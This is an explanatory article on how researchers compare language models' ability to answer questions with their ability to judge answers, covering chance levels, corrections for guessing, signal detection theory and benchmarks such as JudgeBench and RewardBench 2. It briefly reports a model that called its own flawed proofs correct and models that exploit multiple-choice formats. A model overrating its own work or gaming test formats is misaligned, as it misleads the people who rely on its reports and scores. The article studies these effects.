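# Chance levels, base rates and the choice of metric when testing whether language models can judge answers

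## Answering, judging and the gap between them

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It can answer a question, and it can also assess whether a given answer is right. Since the early 2020s, researchers have scored models on both tasks and reported the difference between the scores as a gap. They have most often taken the gap as evidence that models judge better than they answer, and sometimes as evidence of the opposite. The size of the gap, and in some cases its sign, depends on how the researchers set up the test and which score they compute.

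*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the capital of France to illustrate the difference between answering and judging. A tester can ask "What is the capital of France?" and let the model write the answer, or ask "Is Paris the capital of France?" and accept only yes or no. A multiple-choice test could ask which of Lyon, Paris, London and Brussels is the capital. All three questions draw on the same knowledge, but they require different things of the model. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model writing an answer must select it from a combinatorially large set of possible strings, while a model assessing one chooses among a handful of options.

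There are reasons to expect judging to be easier than answering, though they vary with the task. For factual questions, Davidson and colleagues argue that recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. For computational problems, the argument comes from complexity theory. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula can take a long search, whereas checking proposed values only means going through the clauses. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used 3-SAT as one of their test tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, but they warn that judging is not always easier. For example, a proposal for solving climate change raises economic questions that may be no easier to settle than the original one.

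### Why researchers compare the two scores

A model that recognises its mistakes more reliably than it avoids them could filter its own output by writing several answers and submitting one that it approves of. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* using rejection sampling, in which one model writes answers to a question until a judging model accepts one or it reaches ten attempts.

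The model could also learn from its own verdicts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how most such schemes work. The model writes many answers, judges them, and then trains on the ones that pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a variant for mathematical proofs, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained a judge on proofs that mathematicians had scored, then used the judge's scores as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in one go, the second model tended to call its proof correct even where the separate judge easily found flaws. So the team also trained it to assess its own proofs, with a reward for admitting errors. They also worried that the gap between writing and judging would close, because a judge that can no longer catch the writer's errors can't help it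 improve. They therefore used extra computation to label new proofs that were hard to check.

A model that spots flaws could also help human evaluators, who cannot easily check long code or technical arguments. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, evaluators with access to model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than evaluators without them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in reviewing this work that critics can also invent problems. Stronger models cannot be assumed to judge well, either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one deliberately planted flaw. They missed the flaw in many pairs, and the order of presentation affected their choices. The test did not measure how often the same models introduce such flaws into their own proposals, so it cannot show a gap between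 answering and judging in either direction.

Researchers disagree about whether models judge answers better than they produce them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says the literature repeatedly finds that verification is typically easier than generation, and calls this finding reassuring. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite premise, that models generate well but remain weak at verifying their own answers. Some of this disagreement surely reflects differences in models and tasks, but some comes from the measurements, and working out how much requires a few definitions.

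### The pool and the table of verdicts

Generation accuracy, written *p*, is the share of questions a model answers correctly when it writes the answer itself. A judge is a model that is given a question and must either decide whether a single answer is correct or pick the correct one from several. It is also called a "discriminator", "verifier" or "validator". The judge may be the model that wrote the answers or a different one.

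The pool is the set of question-and-answer pairs used to test a judge, and the base rate is the share of correct answers in it. If the pool holds one answer per question, all written by the model under study, then the base rate equals *p*. Many pools are built differently. Davidson and colleagues ask the model to accept the true version of each fact and reject a corrupted version, so the base rate is one half regardless of how many of the facts the model can recall. Chen and colleagues train the model to judge its own solutions. Because these are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, the researchers select equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each batch.

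When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a pool of answers, each verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the judge accepts the answer and whether the answer is correct. An imaginary judge, also used in later sections, accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its pool holds 100 answers, one per question, from a model with a generation accuracy of 60%.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
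| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In the top row, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers, so the true positive rate, *a*, is 0.9. In the row below, it accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, so the false positive rate, *f*, is 0.4. Each rate uses only one kind of answer, so adding more wrong answers of the same difficulty would not change either rate. It would change the column totals and everything that depends on them.

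A judge this lenient is plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic verifiers, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. If those figures are rates, *a* is about 0.84 and *f* is about 0.34.

Unlike a real judge, the imaginary judge has two fixed rates. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that real judges accept correct answers more often on easier problems and reject fewer wrong answers when those come from stronger models. So *a* and *f* describe how a real judge performs on a particular pool of answers.

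### Three quantities with one name

The term "generator-discriminator gap" appears in a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who credit Alex Gray with coining it. They wanted to compare three abilities on the same scale: writing an answer, telling whether an answer has flaws, and describing a flaw. They intended a positive gap between the first two to mean that a judge could improve the model's output. Later authors have used the term, often as "generation-verification gap", for at least three different subtractions.

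The most direct measure, the raw gap, is the judging score minus generation accuracy, with no correction for chance. In the table above, the judge gives the right verdict 78 times out of 100 (54 acceptances and 24 rejections) and the model answers 60 questions correctly, so the raw gap is 18 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues plot a gap of this sort over the course of a model's training on invented facts. One curve shows how often the model produces the fact, another shows how well it judges statements of the fact, and the gap is the area between them. They also define a corrected judging score, which subtracts the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. Their main result, that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, does not depend on the size of the raw gap, because judging was at times well above chance while generation was still near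 zero.

Other papers measure how much better the answers become once a judge has filtered them. This selection gain is the accuracy of the answers that the judge picks or accepts, minus generation accuracy. The imaginary judge accepts 70 answers, of which 54 (77%) are correct, a gain of 17 points over the original 60%. Lu and colleagues call this quantity "verifier gain". Song and colleagues call it the "generation-verification gap", and their definition also covers schemes that give approved answers more weight without discarding the rest. The original generator-discriminator gap is also a kind of selection gain, because Saunders and colleagues scored their judge by the quality of the answer it chose from several samples (best-of-N).

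Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, also measured a selection gain, which they called "DG-DIFF". They had each model write several answers to a question and choose the best, then compared its choice with an answer drawn at random from the same set. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 44.0% with random picks and 46.2% with its own choices, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Only two of the 56 combinations of model and task showed a significant gain. These were models of 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It does show how published results can include both wide gaps and almost no gap, since a judge may give many correct verdicts and still improve little on a random pick when choosing among similar answers.

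The wording of a definition does not always show which subtraction a paper performs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that a positive gap exists whenever verification accuracy exceeds generation accuracy, which sounds like the raw gap. However, its experiment measures a selection gain, with a majority vote in place of a judge. It takes 32 answers to each question and compares the accuracy of the most common answer with the average accuracy of all 32.

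For the remaining quantity, by contrast, a large gap is a fault. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several samples is correct, minus the accuracy of the answers that the judge selects. The difference is the share of questions that the model solved at least once but for which the judge picked a wrong answer. A perfect judge would reduce it to zero. The paper's method combines the scores of many weak judges to make the gap smaller.

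On the coding benchmark for research agents in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, solved 35.3% of the tasks with a single attempt. It solved 48.2% with five attempts when the true test results were used to choose between them. The difference of 12.9 points is the headroom, the most that any judge could gain by choosing among those five attempts. A model judging its own attempts recovered part of this headroom but left a substantial part unused. If a judge brought the submitted solutions to 40%, for example, its selection gain would be 4.7 points and the unused headroom would be 8.2. Each point that a better judge adds to the selection gain reduces the unused headroom by a point. Two papers can therefore describe the same improvement as a growing or a shrinking gap, depending on which of these quantities they call the gap.

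Some papers use "gap" for something other than a difference in accuracy. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model approves of the answer it has just given, right or wrong. *RankAlign*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, sets a stricter test, in which the probability that a model gives to writing an answer should rise and fall with the probability that it gives to calling the answer correct, over a whole range of candidates. A follow-up by Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), explains why even a sensible model would fail that test. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge should accept both as examples, but nobody would expect a model to offer oganesson as often as helium. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics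 Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), the "solver-verifier gap" is a difference in how uncertain the model is about its responses. None of these measures shows by itself whether a model judges more accurately than it answers, so the following sections leave them aside.

### Why the subtraction needs a justification

In the worked example, the raw gap and the selection gain were almost equal, at 18 and 17 points, but only by coincidence. If the same judge assesses 100 answers from a stronger model that gets 90 questions right, it accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, for 87 right verdicts. The model itself scores 90, so the raw gap is minus 3 points, and the model seems to be better at answering than the judge is at assessing. Yet 81 of the 85 answers that the judge accepts are correct, or 95%, so filtering with this judge still raises accuracy by 5 points.

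The trouble starts at the bottom of the scales. A model that knows nothing about a subject will score close to zero when it has to write the answers, but a coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. Chen and colleagues supply a striking case, without drawing attention to it. After they had trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to write better solutions, it averaged 20.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. When the same model judged solutions from another model, its accuracy was 45.95%. Plain subtraction gives judging a lead of about 26 points, for a judge that did worse than the coin. (The two figures come from different answers, and perhaps from different questions, which is one more reason not to subtract them.)

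The highest possible scores also differ. A judge of single answers can in principle reach 100% on any pool, but a judge that selects among answers can do no better than the best ones it receives. Song and colleagues note that for a model with 99% accuracy, the largest possible gap is one percentage point. Jiang and colleagues called it "non-trivial" to compare answering and judging on the same footing, so they took both scores from one set of samples. The random draw and the judge's choice then have the same best and worst possible results.

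Finally, generation accuracy depends on the model and the questions, while the judging score also depends on the pool of answers the judge is given. Davidson and colleagues observe that a judge can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A tester who swaps one for the other can change the judging score, and therefore the raw gap, without changing the model or its generation accuracy.

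The selection gain has the advantage that both terms are shares of correct answers, so a point means the same in each. The raw gap subtracts the share of correct answers from the share of correct verdicts, so anyone who reports it should give readers a reason to think the two scales are comparable. The most obvious difference between the scales is the score a judge can get by guessing.

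## What guessing scores in each test format

The chance level is the expected score of a judge with no information about which answers are correct. It depends on how many responses the test allows and how they are scored. In some formats it also depends on how the judge guesses. For example, a judge that always says "correct" can score higher or lower than one that flips a coin. In the table, *p* is both the generation accuracy and the base rate.

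| Test format | A random guess scores | A fixed habit scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a free-form answer | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Choosing among *k* options | 1/*k* | 1/*k*, if the options come in random order |
| Saying "correct" or "wrong" about one answer | 1/2 | *p* for always "correct", 1 − *p* for always "wrong" |
| Locating one error among *m* steps | 1/*m* | the share of errors at the favoured step |
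| Choosing among the model's own samples | *p* | *p* |
| Choosing the better of two answers, in both orders | 1/4 | 0 for always choosing the first |

A random string almost never matches the right answer to an open question, so guessing scores about zero on free-form tests. Guessing scores higher when few answers are plausible. For example, someone who can tell that the answer must be a US president has about a 1 in 45 chance of guessing it.

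Multiple choice with *k* options raises the chance level to 1/*k* for both the answering model and the judge. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, has five options per question. *STaR* (2022) points out that a model will get about 20% of these questions right however poor its reasoning, and about 30% with simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning. Lu and colleagues used free-form mathematics problems and multiple-choice tests with four or five options, and their judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on all of them. On these tasks, a model that guessed at everything would show a raw gap between judging and answering accuracy of about 50 points in mathematics and 25 to 30 points on the multiple-choice tests.

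Using 1/*k* as the chance level also means assuming that the options themselves contain no clues to the answer. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) checks this with an answer-only baseline, in which the model picks the most probable option without seeing the question. If that baseline scores above 1/*k*, some of the score comes from the wording of the options.

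Suppose a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts says "correct" with probability *q*, whatever the answer. If a share *p* of the answers in the pool are correct, the judge will by chance accept correct answers on a share *pq* of the pool and reject wrong ones on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is one half, these two shares add up to one half for any *p*. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove more generally that uniform guessing among *m* labels scores 1/*m* even if some labels are much more common than others. A judge can beat a coin flip by always giving whichever verdict is right more often, which scores the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If the model answers 20% of questions correctly, a judge that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, and the raw gap is 60 points.

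If a judge has to find the one wrong step in a solution of *m* steps, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/*m*. Solutions usually differ in length, so the chance level is the average of 1/*m* across them, which is higher than one divided by the average length. With equal numbers of 4-step and 20-step solutions, a guesser finds 15% of the errors on average, while one divided by the average length of 12 is only about 8%.

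When the judge chooses among several answers from the same model, a random pick is equivalent to a single answer from that model, so the chance level is *p* and guessing gives a selection gain of zero. Always picking the first sample gives the same result if the samples are in random order. Scores can still fall below chance, as Jiang and colleagues found when LLaMA-2 7B chose among its own answers to trivia questions and its score fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Random guessing or a preference for one position would not explain this drop. Either the model preferred wrong answers or it often failed to name a valid choice, which the researchers scored as a pick of the worst candidate.

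### Correcting for guesses

There is a standard way to put scores with different chance levels on one scale. Suppose a judge knows the right response for a share *w* of the items and guesses on the rest, where it succeeds at the chance level *c*. Its expected score *s* is then *w* + (1 − *w*)*c*, and solving for *w* gives the correction for guessing:

*w* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Suppose a model writes correct answers to 40% of questions, gives the right yes-or-no verdict 70% of the time and picks the correct one of four options 55% of the time. Its raw scores on the last two formats are 30 and 15 points higher than on the first. Subtracting the chance levels of 0, 1/2 and 1/4 and dividing by the remaining range gives corrected scores of 0.40/1, 0.20/0.50 and 0.30/0.75, which all equal 0.40. The model knows the same share of the material in every format, and both gaps come entirely from guessing.

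The correction assumes that the judge either knows the response or has no idea, and that the tester has the right value of *c*. For yes-or-no verdicts, *c* depends on how the judge guesses. The judge from the previous section, with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, behaves exactly like one that knows half of the verdicts and says "correct" 80% of the time on the other half. It gives 78 right verdicts on the first pool of 100 answers, so a tester who assumes it guesses by coin flip would estimate the share of verdicts it knows as (0.78 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.56, which is too high. The judge's guesses are right 56% of the time on this pool, because it usually guesses "correct" and most of the answers are correct. Using 0.56 for *c* gives the true share of 0.50.

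Real judges can favor one verdict when they guess. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that each judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" at a rate estimated from its results. That rate was 0.99 for Llama2-70B and 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B. On a pool with 20% correct answers, their guesses would be right about 21% and 69% of the time, so the two judges would need very different corrections. On a pool with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, both chance levels would be 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, has the same form as the correction but estimates *c* from how often the judge says "correct" and how often the answers are correct.

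The formula also assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses at random, and this is harder to fix. A judge that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, which the formula converts to 0.33, as if the judge knew a third of the answers outright. Most judges probably have partial knowledge of this kind, and for them the correction no longer makes formats comparable. It can still show how much of a raw gap guessing alone could produce.

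### Pairs judged in both orders

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured the first answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve kinds of bias, including position bias, and reports that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them.

A common remedy is to show each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other contained subtle errors. It counted a judge as right if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders, or chose it once and declared a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties counted as wrong.

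Under this rule, a judge that chooses between the two answers by coin flip must be right in both orders, so it scores 1/4. A judge that always chooses the first answer contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0. A judge that guesses evenly among "first", "second" and "tie" scores 1/3, the most that independent blind guesses can achieve. A judge with a consistent preference unrelated to correctness, as a preference for longer answers might be, gives the same verdict in both orders and is right half the time. Reward models are trained to give each answer a numerical score on its own, so order doesn't affect them and their chance level is also 1/2.

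Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the random baseline throughout, so they describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, as no better than random guessing. That is true if GPT-4o consistently preferred one answer for irrelevant reasons whenever it couldn't judge a pair. If it chose at random in those cases, it could judge about 34% of the pairs. The table applies both corrections to some of their other results. The three language models in the table used a longer prompt that told them to write their own answer first.

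| Judge | Score | Corrected, chance 1/4 | Corrected, chance 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 80.9% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 64.3% | does not apply | 0.29 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork reward model have the same score, and Tan and colleagues call their accuracy comparable. Whether they are equally good judges depends on what Claude did when it was unsure. The share of pairs on which Claude gave contradictory verdicts would help to settle this, since random guessing produces contradictions half the time and a consistent preference never does. The fine-tuned judge PandaLM ranked last with 13.1%, well below the score expected from random guessing. Ignorance alone would not produce a score that low, but a strong habit of favoring one position or frequent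 ties could.

Several generations of models have followed the newest ones in these results, which date from early 2025. Even then, o3-mini at high effort scored far above every possible chance level, so the claim that strong models barely beat guessing on this benchmark was already out of date for reasoning models.

Tan and colleagues also compared judging with answering. On 154 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, GPT-4o answered 48.7% correctly and judged 50.6% of the pairs correctly, a raw gap of 2 points. If every question had ten options, the answering score corrected for guessing is 0.43. The corrected judging score is lower: 0.34 if GPT-4o guessed at random when unsure, and 0.01 if it followed a consistent preference. Judging stays ahead only if GPT-4o favoured one position when unsure, because those guesses would have scored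 zero. The two-point gap is too small to interpret without knowing how GPT-4o guessed.

### Four candidates instead of two

Another way to lower the chance level is to add wrong candidates. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, consists of pairs and lists 50% as the score of a random model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built its successor, *RewardBench 2*, with one correct and three wrong answers per prompt in five of the six domains, which lowers chance to 25%. They wanted to leave more room for improvement and to make low scores easier to distinguish from guessing.

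The second benefit is that a guesser's corrected score varies less on four-way choices than on pairs. Random guessing on 100 pairs gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the score falls between 45 and 55 about seven times in ten. In general, the standard deviation of the proportion correct is the square root of *c*(1 − *c*)/*n* for *n* items with chance level *c*. For 100 four-way choices it is 4.3 points, only slightly smaller, but the correction for guessing magnifies the difference because it divides by 1 − *c*. After correction, the standard deviation is 10 points for 100 pairs and 5.8 points for 100 four-way choices.

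This matters most on the hardest material. One domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The reward model LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 35.0% there. That is 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or almost three standard deviations, although the same score on pairs would be below chance. The model could do the task, but not well, with a corrected score of 0.13.

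Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Some of that drop comes from the lower chance level, since guessing scores 50% on the old benchmark's pairs and 25% on the new one's four-way choices. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests several small judges on both benchmarks. One of them, Qwen3-4B with rubrics written by another model, scored 82.3% on the pairs and 54.4% on the four-way choices, or about 0.65 and 0.39 after correction for guessing. If it had known the answers to the same share of questions on both benchmarks and guessed the rest, it would have scored 73% on the second, so the lower chance level explains about 9 of the 28 points. The format would explain more if the judge relied on graded evidence, because each extra candidate is another opportunity for a wrong answer to look better than the right one. Another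 judge in the comparison, Rubric-ARM-8B, scored 62.0% on the four-way choices, or 0.49 after correction. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

The average that Malik and colleagues publish has no single chance level because their sixth domain, Ties, has its own scoring rule. Ties contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves this domain out. Without Ties, the top model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.7%, or 0.80 after correction for chance.

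### Repeated tries

The standard deviation of 5 points for coin flips on 100 pairs applies to a single attempt. Researchers often try several prompts, with different instructions or worked examples, and report the best result. If 20 prompts all produce blind guessing on the same 100 pairs, the best score will average about 59%. The correction for guessing would turn that into 0.18, which wrongly suggests that the judge can determine almost a fifth of the verdicts without guessing.

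Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. Let *F*(*j*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *j* of *n* items right. The best of *t* independent guessers gets at most *j* right only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*j*)^*t*. The expected best score is therefore

(1/*n*) × Σ *j* [*F*(*j*)^*t* − *F*(*j* − 1)^*t*], summed over *j* from 0 to *n*.

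When a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best score from 10 tries is about 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 tries to reach the same score, so a larger test protects well against lucky prompts.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 choices of worked examples for each combination. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best random guesser. They deliberately chose difficult models and tasks, and the share was lower in other teams' published results, between 3% and 10%. The formula is also somewhat strict, because it treats the guessers as independent, while prompts for the same model tend to produce similar errors. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and scoring it once on another, where the ordinary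 chance level applies. Otherwise, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 conference papers on prompting with examples. In three of them, the researchers said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those three papers gave the number tried.

Repeated tries on a single question raise the chance level much faster if the guesser is told when to stop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined experiments in which a model reviewed and revised its answers but stopped once an answer matched the true label, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. When they repeated this procedure on CommonsenseQA with up to two revisions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 85.5%.

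They then replaced the revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. After a wrong first answer, four of the five options remain, so the first guess fixes a quarter of the errors on average. The second fixes a third of the rest, which brings the total to half of the original errors. Two guesses therefore raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, and four would take any model to 100%. The 12.1-point gain for GPT-3.5 is close to the 13.9 points it gained by revising its answers, and GPT-4 gains more from guessing than it did from revising.

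The same comparison isn't possible for free-form problems, which have no short list of options to exhaust. When labels were used to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics, and blind guessing is a poor explanation for that gain. However, the model still didn't have to judge whether its answers were correct, because the labels supplied that information. When Huang and colleagues removed the labels and let the models decide whether to change an answer, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% in mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA.

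## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests at equal ability

Unlike the correction for guessing, signal detection theory allows for partial knowledge. Psychologists developed it to study how people make decisions about faint or uncertain signals. It separates a judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones and its tendency to say "correct". It also predicts how the same judge would score in different test formats.

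### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence, a single number that tends to be higher when the answer is correct. The evidence is noisy because some wrong answers look convincing and some correct ones look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from wrong answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence from correct answers follows a bell curve of the same width with mean *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), and the distance between the two means is the judge's sensitivity. At *d'* = 0, the curves coincide and the judge can only guess. At *d'* = 1, they still overlap enough that about 31% of correct answers fall below the midpoint between the two means.

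To give a yes-or-no verdict, the judge accepts every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold *t*. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The true positive rate *a* is then Φ(*d'* − *t*) and the false positive rate *f* is Φ(−*t*). A tester who knows both rates can work backwards with *z*, the inverse of Φ:

*d'* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*)

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies when language models act, using this formula and a second one for the threshold's distance from the midpoint, *c* = −½[*z*(*a*) + *z*(*f*)]. The imaginary judge with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4 has a *d'* of 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and a *c* of −0.51, so its threshold lies about half a standard deviation from the midpoint towards acceptance. Real models' thresholds can shift with the prompt. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) told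 GPT-5 and two other models that one of two possible responses carried a high risk, and all three adjusted their thresholds accordingly.

### The same judge in different formats

An unbiased judge puts its threshold at the midpoint, *d'*/2. It then judges correct and wrong answers with equal accuracy, so its yes-or-no accuracy is Φ(*d'*/2) whatever the base rate.

Given one correct and one wrong answer, the judge picks the one with more evidence. The difference in evidence has mean *d'* and standard deviation √2, because both answers contribute noise. The probability that the judge chooses correctly is therefore Φ(*d'*/√2), which is also the judge's AUROC.

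With *k* options, the correct answer has to beat *k* − 1 wrong ones. If its evidence is *x*, each wrong answer falls below it with probability Φ(*x*), and all of them do with probability Φ(*x*)^(*k* − 1). Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives

accuracy = ∫ φ(*x* − *d'*) Φ(*x*)^(*k* − 1) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table gives the results for two levels of sensitivity, with the scores after correction for guessing in brackets.

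| Format | *d'* = 1 | *d'* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, unbiased | 0.69 (0.38) | 0.84 (0.68) |
| Two options | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.84) |
| Four options | 0.55 (0.40) | 0.82 (0.76) |
| Ten options | 0.34 (0.27) | 0.67 (0.64) |

All the scores in a column describe the same judge. The correction removes some of the differences between formats, but a judge with *d'* = 1 still scores almost twice as high on pairs as on ten options. No fixed adjustment would remove the remaining differences, because they change with sensitivity. For example, yes-or-no and four-option scores are nearly equal at *d'* = 1 but 0.08 apart at *d'* = 2.

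Pairs are easier than single answers because the judge can use information about both answers. The imaginary judge is right 75% of the time on a pool with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and would be right 78% of the time with an unbiased threshold. It would score 86% on pairs and 71% on four options. The advantage of pairs does not depend on the assumption of bell curves. For example, the judge might instead classify half of the answers reliably and guess on the rest. If its chances of classifying the two answers in a pair are independent, it can classify at least one of them in three quarters of pairs. Guessing right on half of the remaining pairs brings its score to 87.5%.

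Vision researchers routinely make such conversions. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a four-alternative clinical test of depth perception, adjusts for format before comparing its results with those of an older two-alternative test, because a person needs a stronger signal to reach 75% correct with four alternatives. The required *d'* is about 1.7 with four alternatives and about 0.95 with two.

Writing an answer can be treated, very roughly, as a multiple-choice test with a great many options. A judge with *d'* = 3 gives the right yes-or-no verdict 93% of the time, but the same judge picks the correct answer from among 999 wrong ones only about 41% of the time. Language models don't literally compare a thousand answers, but the example shows that raw accuracy can be 50 points lower for writing answers than for judging them, even when the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the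 same in both tasks.

### When the curves are not so simple

These conversions assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*) tested this assumption on three small open models, using the average log-probability of each model's own answer as the evidence. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. The spread for wrong answers was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85 times the spread for correct ones.

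When the two distributions have unequal widths, the formula for *d'* gives different results for the same evidence depending on the threshold. Suppose the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.6 times that for right answers, and the means are 1.5 of the wrong answers' standard deviations apart. A lenient judge that accepts half of the wrong answers would appear to have a *d'* of 0.9, and a strict one that accepts 7% of them would appear to have a *d'* of 1.5. Converting these values would predict accuracies of 74% and 86% on pairs, but both judges would actually score 78%. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* (Das and Geisler, 2021) provides software for these calculations that doesn't assume equal widths, but a tester still needs verdicts at several thresholds, or graded scores, to estimate the widths.

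The formulas for choices also assume that the evidence for each option is independent. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, a study of human memory, describes this as reasonable when the items shown together do not resemble each other systematically, but answers to the same question usually do. If a familiar topic makes every option look plausible, this shared error cancels out when the judge compares the options but still distorts its verdicts on single answers. If the evidence for two options has correlation *r*, accuracy on pairs becomes Φ(*d'*/√(2(1 − *r*))). At *d'* = 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises accuracy on pairs from 76% to 84%, while yes-or-no accuracy stays at 69%.

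Cacioli also tested whether two formats give the same sensitivity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities on trivia questions gave a sensitivity of 1.39, measured with a version of *d'* that allows the two distributions to have unequal widths. That value would predict a score of roughly 67% on four-option questions, but the model scored 97.5%, which corresponds to a *d'* of 3.31. The discrepancy is only weak evidence against the theory, because the wrong answers in the first test were the model's own errors, while those in the second were chosen by topic, length and similarity. A spot-check also found that the automatic grader had missed about 30% of the correct free-form answers, and small changes in accuracy near 97.5% produce large changes in *d'*.

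### What a list of options adds

In a standard multiple-choice question, one option is always correct. A judge can therefore choose an answer it would have rejected if shown alone, or find the right one by eliminating the others. Asking for a separate verdict on each option removes both advantages. At *d'* = 1, a judge picks the right one of four options 55% of the time. When it judges each option separately, it accepts the correct one and rejects all three wrong ones only about 30% of the time, even with the best threshold.

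Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, removed the guarantee that the correct answer was listed by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In one question out of *k*, the replaced option was the correct answer. When models reasoned before seeing the altered options, most lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 recognised only 58% of the cases in which the correct answer was missing.

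The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
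| MMLU (57 subjects, four options) | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
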